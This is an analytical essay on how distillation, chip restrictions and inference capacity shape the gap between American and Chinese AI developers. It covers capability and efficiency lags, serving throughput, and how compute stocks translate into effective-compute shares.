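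Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally give customers all those probabilities. A rival can still collect the teacher's written answers, discard the wrong ones and train its own model on the rest. Most people now call this distillation too. Ettinger and colleagues did it openly with two downloadable models, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For some programming problems, they generated up to 16 solutions per problem and kept those that passed automatic tests.

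Distillation saves compute because the student model learns from good answers that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. It also needs little data. DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 examples from R1, which is about 4 billion tokens at around 5,000 tokens per example. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on these examples once takes less than 10²¹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used to pretrain it.

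Distillation meets Ho's condition better than the other routes do. The laboratory with the best model can distill it into cheaper versions, but has no stronger teacher to learn from. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports, from a large set of controlled experiments, that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that depends on the student's size. A follower that learns from someone else's model meets the first requirement because the teacher already exists, but its advantage from distillation shrinks as it gets more compute for a student of a given size.

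### How much it saves

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The compute figures below assume that Alibaba pretrained every model size on 18 trillion tokens, the number Cloutier and colleagues give for the largest.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Approximate training compute | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
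| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student took almost as much compute to train as its teacher, R1, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The first two rows therefore show almost no reduction in compute. A fairer test would compare the student with what it could have done without the teacher.

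*DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with reinforcement learning applied directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, that model scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The distilled 14B model beat it on all three, and the distilled 7B model beat it on both mathematics tests. On these figures, distillation reduces the number of parameters needed by a factor of roughly two to five. It also avoids the compute for reinforcement learning on the distilled models.

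Ho finds much larger savings by comparing distilled models with ordinary ones. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Much of that difference probably comes from learning to reason at length at all, which the ordinary Qwen2.5 models hadn't done.

Olmo 3 gives a broader comparison. Ettinger and colleagues trained its 32-billion-parameter version on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, so it used about a sixth of the pretraining compute. Ho describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size on several benchmarks, but Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrows the gap to them. A later version with more reinforcement learning scored higher than Qwen 3 on AIME 2025 (78.1% to 70.9%) but lower on GPQA (57.5% to 67.3%). Olmo 3 combined distillation with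 better data and training methods, so Ho treats 6× as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

OpenAI's "mini" models are a third source of evidence. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, but people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time in direct comparisons.

Ho concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That seems about right. The evidence mixes reductions in tokens, parameters and compute, and none of it comes from a company secretly distilling a closed frontier model, which is the case that matters most for concentration. If the true factor is three, distillation narrows a 10:1 gap in compute to about 3:1 in effective compute.

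### What students fail to learn

Small students score much lower than their teacher, and the gap depends on the test. The smallest model in the table scores 13 points below the teacher on MATH-500 and 51 points below it on AIME. It beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but it trails GPT-4o on one of the two programming tests that DeepSeek reports and gets only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. A company could make it look like a frontier model by advertising only the mathematics scores. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

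Factual knowledge may be harder to pass on than reasoning. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that depend on recall, and *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar imbalance when distillation takes place between pretraining and post-training. But a distilled model that knows less than its teacher can still know more than it would have learned without distillation. Ettinger and colleagues think their 7-billion-parameter model trails Qwen 3 on knowledge tests mainly because Alibaba distilled its small models from its largest one.

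Imitation also stops helping after a while. When Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on further answers from Qwen 3 32B, its performance fell. Performance improved when they instead paired each of those answers with a worse one from a much smaller model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better one. Olmo 3 32B's AIME 2025 score rose from 66.2% after imitation to 70.7% after the paired comparisons and 78.1% after the longest reinforcement learning run.

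That last step, reinforcement learning, takes chips and engineering that a teacher model can't supply. The run used 28 servers, 20 of them to generate attempts, or 224 H100s if each server held the usual eight. Many companies can afford that, but frontier agents train on longer tasks, which need far more compute. Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 researchers, argues that a model that reasons well in many settings typically needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its experiments that going beyond today's limits may still require stronger base models and larger runs.

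### The dispute over Chinese models

In April 2026, the White House accused China of distilling American models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also argued that the distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of the owners' terms (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortened development and reduced its cost. They also accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique.

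Chinese officials also defend distillation as a standard technique in AI development. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, says they did so when American officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' outputs can be used to build competing models.

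An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

The amounts of data support parts of both accounts. Since 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning, billions of tokens from Claude or GPT could improve a model substantially. Based on Anthropic's allegation of at least 10 million exchanges, Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. That is less than 1% of the 18 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen2.5, so the companies must have got most of their pretraining data elsewhere. They have also produced methods that others copy, including GRPO.

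The case against DeepSeek's original R1 is weaker than the advisory suggests. The agencies' list of American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1 and can only have helped with later versions. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek didn't deliberately add any in the last phase of pretraining. Outsiders can't check this claim or most of the agencies' allegations.

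### What may slow the spread

A follower needs access to a model to distil it. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They put the delay before Anthropic's Fable at 114 days, assuming that training of its Mythos model ended in mid-February 2026. Such delays aren't new and, judging by these two examples, they have become shorter. A leader more worried about copying could keep its best model for its own researchers or a few trusted customers.

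Leading developers can also make their public models less useful for distillation. The September advisory recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation far more aggressively that month. Chinese researchers say that GPT-6 and Claude Fable models now put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The drawback is that a company that mistakes a paying customer for a distiller gives that customer a worse product.

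The November rule on remote access to American chips also makes copying harder, because a follower still needs compute to use what it has learned. Parekh relays that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and that it has dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the chip rules and the laboratories' safeguards are already delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

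The effects of restricting chips and restricting distillation multiply. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement, including tighter limits on chip sales and smuggling, would raise America's lead over China in available compute from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. If distillation makes Chinese developers three times as efficient, a 6:1 lead in raw compute is only a 2:1 lead in effective compute. If those developers lost both the chips and the distillation, the lead in effective compute would rise to 12:1. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy is more likely than strict enforcement, so the real change should be smaller.

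Neither restriction affects models that anyone can already download. Olmo 3's teachers were both open Chinese models, and a developer shut out of Claude and GPT could use newer ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, in the same way. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot trained K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. If so, some of Fable 5's capabilities are already available to developers who have never had access to it.

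## How far followers lag behind leaders

If restrictions on chips and distillation work, Chinese developers should fall further behind American ones. Analysts usually measure this gap as a capability lag, the number of months between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it.

### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the level of the follower's best model. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best model, which has to be forecast. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead on some scale and gains 20 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The backward-looking lag is then six months, and the forward-looking lag is ten months.

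In practice, developers release models at intervals, and a follower's backward lag grows by a month every month until it releases something better. If a follower releases a model every six months, and each is five months behind on the day it comes out, the follower will be eleven months behind just before its next release and eight months behind on average. Lags measured on release day therefore understate the follower's average lag.

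### What analysts have measured

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index (the ECI) since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. It measured the lag on each day as the time since the top American score was last no higher than that day's top Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023. The calculation covers models released up to December 2025.

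Open-weight models seem to be closer to the frontier. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months, or 8 ECI points, for January to May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so these figures largely describe the same developers as the seven-month estimate. The four-month figure also depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model has to have the higher score, the lag is six months.

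Cloutier and colleagues compared open and closed models separately in three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In the reasoning era, an open model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence for that trend, and with the six-month figure, the time fell by only 30% between the reasoning era and the current one. They also measure how long it takes to match an era's first leading model, which by then is no longer the best. Anthropic had already announced its stronger Mythos Preview when Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5.

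Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and estimates of its lag behind the US frontier depend on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found a backward lag of only 1.2–1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index. On the ECI, a preliminary score of 155.5 placed K3 between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, and fitted trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because it accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, whereas agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index.

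The forward lag was longer. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with an interval of about 9 to 14 months. Anthropic's scores had been rising by 25 ECI points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot.

The restrictions of November 2026 are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Delayed releases are one way that could happen. The Business Times reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and that the new limits on computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its releases to double if it loses its overseas chips. In the example above, doubling the release interval from six months to twelve would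 raise the average lag from eight months to eleven. The lag for China as a whole would grow by less, because another Chinese developer might release a better model in the meantime.

### One model, several lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests. CAISI's method resembles the ECI's. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, using the formula

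chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale in CAISI (2026), a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released in the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's own test scores suggested a lag of about two months, but DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* show similar variation in the estimated lag for a newer model.

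| Model | Basis of comparison | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subject areas | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long simulated cyberattacks | just under 7 months |
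| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 months |

Some of this variation probably comes from developers training for well-known benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 7 percentage points below GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, but 34 points below it on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. PortBench may also be harder, which would spread the scores out more. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

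Followers also catch up in some skills long before others. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips, but on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In May 2026, Amodei estimated that China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* presented K3's arrival ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 attempts, while the best models averaged 20. K3's general benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence against Amodei's estimate. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model 6–7 months behind on a cyber version of the ECI.

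Analysts can date a model only from when they learn of it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and counting from that date would lengthen scaling01's forward lag to more than 12 months. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were holding back even stronger models in July, and that their more thorough safety testing might add another month to the true lag. Smaller errors overstate the lag, since UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested.

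With so few models, an error in one score can change the estimated lag by months. K3's score on Epoch AI's ECI has a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The bottom of that range is just below GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), and the top is level with GPT-5.5 (April 2026). K3's lag could therefore be from about three months to a little over seven, before allowing for errors in the American scores. A lag of "four to eight months" is about as precise as the evidence for mid-2026 allows.

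### Less compute or worse methods

Even a perfectly measured capability lag would not show how long efficiency gains take to spread, because a follower can be behind due to less compute, worse methods and data, or both. The efficiency lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level of training efficiency, and it can be much shorter or longer than the capability lag.

Suppose a leader's training compute grows 5× a year and its methods improve 3× a year. Its effective compute then grows 15× a year, or about 4.9× in seven months. One follower learns every method on the day the leader does but has only 1/4.9 of the leader's compute. A second follower has as much compute as the leader but methods only 1/4.9 as efficient. Both are seven months behind in capability. The first has no efficiency lag, while the second lags by about 17 months in efficiency, because methods improving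 3× a year take that long to improve 4.9×.

If a follower already has the leader's methods but has fewer chips, more chips would help it and copying would not. A follower with as many chips as the leader but worse methods could close the whole gap by copying. Someone who knows only that a country is seven months behind can't tell whether export controls or better secrecy would do more to keep it there.

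The lag also depends on what the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that progressed mostly by copying would also slow down once it had copied what was available, while one that relied on its own research could keep going and overtake the leader.

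### What matched models can show

To separate the two kinds of lag, researchers need the training compute and release dates of models with about the same capability. They also need these figures for some of the leader's smaller models, to find out when the leader could first match the follower's score using the same compute. The time between that date and the follower's release is an estimate of the efficiency lag.

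Epoch AI's data allow a rough comparison for 2025. The models below all scored between 138 and 142 on the ECI. The last column gives Epoch AI's confidence in each compute estimate.

| Model | Release | ECI | Training compute | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Confident |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | January 2025 | 141.0 | no estimate | Unknown |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 138.7 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Likely |
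| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 141.8 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Confident |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 139.6 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Confident |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Even if Anthropic's methods were improving 10× a year, three months would account for only a 1.8× gain. Taken literally, these figures mean DeepSeek trained more efficiently than Anthropic and was behind only because it had less compute. But DeepSeek's figure excludes the compute used for any American model whose outputs R1 learned from, which could explain part of the difference.

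OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b doesn't show an American lead in efficiency either, since it came out more than six months after the first R1, took slightly more compute and scored about the same. But OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model that anyone can download. o3-mini would be a better comparison, since it came out 11 days after R1 and scored slightly higher, but OpenAI has not published how much compute it took, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek was ahead or behind in efficiency. The answer also depends on which American company one treats as the leader, since Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute as R1 for a similar score.

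Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that developers rarely publish their training compute and that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. About half of the models that Our World in Data tracks have no estimate, and almost none of the models that led the field in the past year have one. A 30× error would be more than enough to reverse the comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. Ritchie argues that the companies could publish the numbers immediately, because they already have to calculate them for regulators.

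Most of the missing compute figures are for the leaders' models. Chinese developers of open-weight models usually publish a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, so outsiders can calculate the compute with the usual shortcut. Epoch AI's 2026 data give no training compute for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but didn't say which ones. That figure is also only an upper limit, and a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply very different efficiency from one that took 10²⁵.

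## Compute for running models

Capability lags compare one developer's best model with another's. What a company or country can do with AI also depends on how many copies of a model it can run at once, how fast they work and how long it can keep them running. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country can get far more work done.

Serving capacity is how much inference a stock of chips can do, measured in tokens per second or in agents running at the same time. It depends on the model, the length of the inputs and the speed each user gets, so a figure is hard to interpret unless these are stated.

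### Why memory limits serving

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token in a cache. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires reading the cache as well as the parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long each stage takes:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

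Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model, running on one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. At 4 bits each, the model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and writing 1,000 tokens takes at least 0.87 seconds, however little arithmetic is involved.

Serving many users together spreads the fixed time for moving data across all of them. With B users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, the rack needs 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for moving data, and the longer of the two determines the total time. They are equal at about 870 users. Going from 100 users to 870 raises the rack's output sixfold and lowers each user's speed by only about 30%. Beyond that point, adding users slows everyone down without raising output.

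After fitting the calculation to 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated that real systems reach about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, which gives roughly 400,000 output tokens per second for the rack.

Peak FLOP/s can therefore be misleading. The newer GB300 rack has a 50% higher 4-bit peak than the GB200 but the same memory bandwidth, so it can't generate an answer for a single user any faster.

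The GB300 has more memory than the GB200, which matters for agents because they carry a long history of instructions, code and results. Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token by Epoch AI's figures, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of history needs about 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes, enough for at most 2,900 such agents once the model is loaded.

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) measured this effect in *AgentX* by replaying recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In their tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. Most of the input repeats what the model has already processed, so a system with enough memory can reuse its cache. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but its cache held about twice as many tokens because the model's parameters take up the same space on both. With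 384 agents running, the B300 system had 91% of the input cached in fast memory. The B200 system had only 73% with 196 agents, and had to fetch nearly 20% from slower memory.

Serving software can matter as much as the chip. When both ran the same open-source serving program on the Chinese model GLM 5.3, Nvidia's hardware was up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's at one speed. With AMD's own program, AMD's chips were more cost-efficient than Nvidia's GB300 rack at some speeds. In another test, dividing a model poorly among GB200 chips cut output by 40%.

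### Counting agents

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares chips for inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) describes the index as covering memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6× while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6×.

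The gap implies a large difference between old and new chips. If the old chips stayed in use and performed as before, new chips added 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of agent capacity for every unit of each that existed at the start of the year. The new chips could therefore run about 2.25 times as many agents per FLOP/s as the old ones. If one company had only old chips and another had the same raw compute in new ones, the first would have 31% of their combined agent capacity and the second 69%.

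Epoch AI's calculation from May gave a smaller difference, with compute growing 3.4× a year and memory bandwidth 4.1×. Epoch projected that serving capacity would grow at about the same rate as compute. But it treated each request as a single exchange, with the whole input processed from scratch, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Agents reuse most of their input, so memory limits them more. That may explain much of the disagreement between the two estimates, although they also cover different sets of chips.

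Electricity is scarce in many places, so some buyers care most about how many agents they can run per megawatt. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns. The test doubles the number of simulated agents until the system misses its speed targets, then searches for the highest number that meets them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest target requires 75% of requests to get at least 20 tokens per second and 95% to get their first token within 10 seconds. The hardest requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds. The same chips can therefore run many slow agents or fewer fast ones.

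In the first results, Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran far more agents per megawatt than its older Hopper chips, and full racks did better than single servers. The comparison with AMD is less fair, because Nvidia tuned its own Blackwell entries while Artificial Analysis set up AMD's. The power figures cover only the AI chips and their memory. A data centre also needs power for cooling, networking and ordinary processors, so it would run fewer agents per megawatt drawn from the grid. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* points out that such tests measure whether a system can serve agents, not whether the agents do their tasks correctly.

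### The falling price of a fixed capability

Better models and software let the same chips do more work. Companies seldom publish what it costs them to run their models, so outsiders mostly track prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

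Prices fall fastest for new capabilities, by about 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which don't let a company run more agents on the same chips. One reader of the article objected that investors may also be subsidising some of the low prices.

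*The Price of Progress* isolates the software gain by looking at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. It finds a total price decline of 5–10× a year and attributes about 3× to algorithms. Since the factors multiply, that is between half and two thirds of the decline on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the underlying figures as 3.22× for algorithms on GPQA Diamond (interval 1.54× to 6.75×) and about 1.3× for hardware, or about 4× combined. If these figures also applied to Roodman and Bye's data, margins, competition and differences in method would have to account for a further factor of three.

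Even open-model prices are an imperfect measure of cost. One objection, accepted in a reply under *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, is that many hosts probably set prices for fast responses, which are more expensive to provide. Using the cheapest host for each model should reduce the problem.

Tracking only the cheapest model at each date also shows a steeper fall in prices than tracking the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models for quality and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or only about 2.1×. Excluding benchmarks that models may have seen in training changed that rate by 0.49 log points, so the figure is imprecise. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens as each token got cheaper.

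A compute holder that always runs the newest model may not be able to run many more copies each year. According to *The Price of Progress*, running frontier models gets 3–18× more expensive each year because they are larger and reason for longer. Chips that could run a given number of copies of the best model a year ago can now run many more copies of that same model, but perhaps fewer copies of today's best model.

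### Nine times as many AI workers

Parrack uses serving capacity to argue that the United States has room to slow its frontier research for safety. Even if Chinese models caught up, America's 9:1 advantage in compute would let it run about nine times as many AI workers across the economy and the military. Parrack says that would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker and still have more agents than China everywhere else.

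The argument rests on this product:

ratio of AI workers = ratio of raw compute × ratio of the fractions used for serving × ratio of agents per unit of compute

The result is nine only if the raw ratio is nine and the other two are each one. Other sources give lower raw ratios. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or roughly 7:1. AI Futures Project uses 5:1.

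Parrack calls 9:1 "something of a floor" because China also needs compute for research. If China used half of its compute for research and America used only the same absolute amount, America would have 8.5 units left for every 0.5 of China's, or 17:1. If five American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 13:1. But American companies currently use much of their compute for research, and Anthropic used less than a third of its compute spending to serve customers in early 2026. If a third of all American compute went to serving customers, and China used half of its own for that purpose, the ratio would be only 6:1. The government or the companies could move chips from research to serving in an emergency, so 9:1 is a better description of what America could do than of what it does now.

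The number of agents that each unit of compute can run probably differs between the United States and China too. Pilz and Khan projected an American lead of 10:1 in arithmetic but 6:1 in memory bandwidth. Reducing Parrack's 9:1 in the same proportion gives 5.4:1 for work limited by memory bandwidth. Software could push the ratio back up, since the AMD results show how badly agents can run on chips with less mature serving programs. Quilici and colleagues' published results don't include Huawei's chips, so the size of this effect in China is unclear.

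The choice of model can outweigh all these corrections. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. Working day and night, agents using today's best models would supply as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. On the same hardware, agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro would supply as many hours as about 8 billion employees, which is 11 to 57 times as many. A country with a ninth of its rival's compute could therefore run more agents than the rival by using a model that needs less compute.

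Those agents would be worse at hard tasks, though, and more attempts only partly make up for that. Kimi K3 made 41 attempts in the British and American tests. If its true success rate on the most serious exploits were 1%, nine times as many attempts would yield about four successes, still far below the best models' average of 20.

Parrack assumes that the United States and China have equally good models. This is a cautious estimate of America's position as long as the leading Chinese models have open weights, because American companies can run those models on their own chips, while China can't do the same with Claude or GPT. The assumption would become less safe if Chinese developers took the lead and stopped releasing weights.

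The last premise is that more workers get more done. This is true of separate jobs, such as answering customers or checking thousands of programs for flaws, but less true of a single project whose steps depend on each other. If a fifth of a project has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, nine agents finish it about 3.5 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast. A country with nine million agents would complete that project hardly any sooner than a country with one million, but it could take on nine times as many projects.

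There also has to be enough useful work for the agents to do. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. If demand falls short, a holder's last few million agents may add very little.

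Raw compute share is a better guide to how many agents a holder can run than to who has the best model. Doubling the chips roughly doubles the number of agents that can run, whereas under the 2020 scaling law, doubling training compute lowers the loss by only about 3%. Private training methods also matter less when everyone can run the same open model. Compute share is most reliable when holders have chips of similar age and memory and use similar fractions of them to serve models. It works particularly well for whole countries, because the chips running the agents don't all need to be in one place.

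## Turning compute stocks into effective-compute shares

A stock of chips converts fairly directly into a number of running agents. Converting it into a share of the world's effective training compute takes two more numbers for every holder:

effective share of holder i = (Eᵢ × uᵢ × Cᵢ) ÷ (the sum of E × u × C over all holders)

C is the compute stock, u is the fraction of it that becomes useful training arithmetic, and E is the efficiency multiplier, measured against the same reference method for everyone. Alder and Birch have equal stocks, so their shares depend only on E × u, which is 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 for Alder and 3 × 0.20 = 0.60 for Birch. This gives the same shares as before, 33% and 67%.

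*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar product for a single developer:

Y = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier, and Y is the length of task an AI agent completes half the time. The paper assumes only that F is differentiable. Shares of effective compute don't depend on F, so they are easier to calculate than shares of capability, but they are less informative because a holder with ten times the effective compute isn't ten times as capable.

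### What cancels

If every holder has the same E and the same u, both come out of the sum:

(E × u × Cᵢ) ÷ (E × u × the sum of C) = Cᵢ ÷ (the sum of C)

The right-hand side is the raw share, which then equals the effective-compute share exactly, whether methods improve 1.3× or 60× a year. The same algebra explains the remark by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that a tenfold gap stays tenfold when both sides benefit equally.

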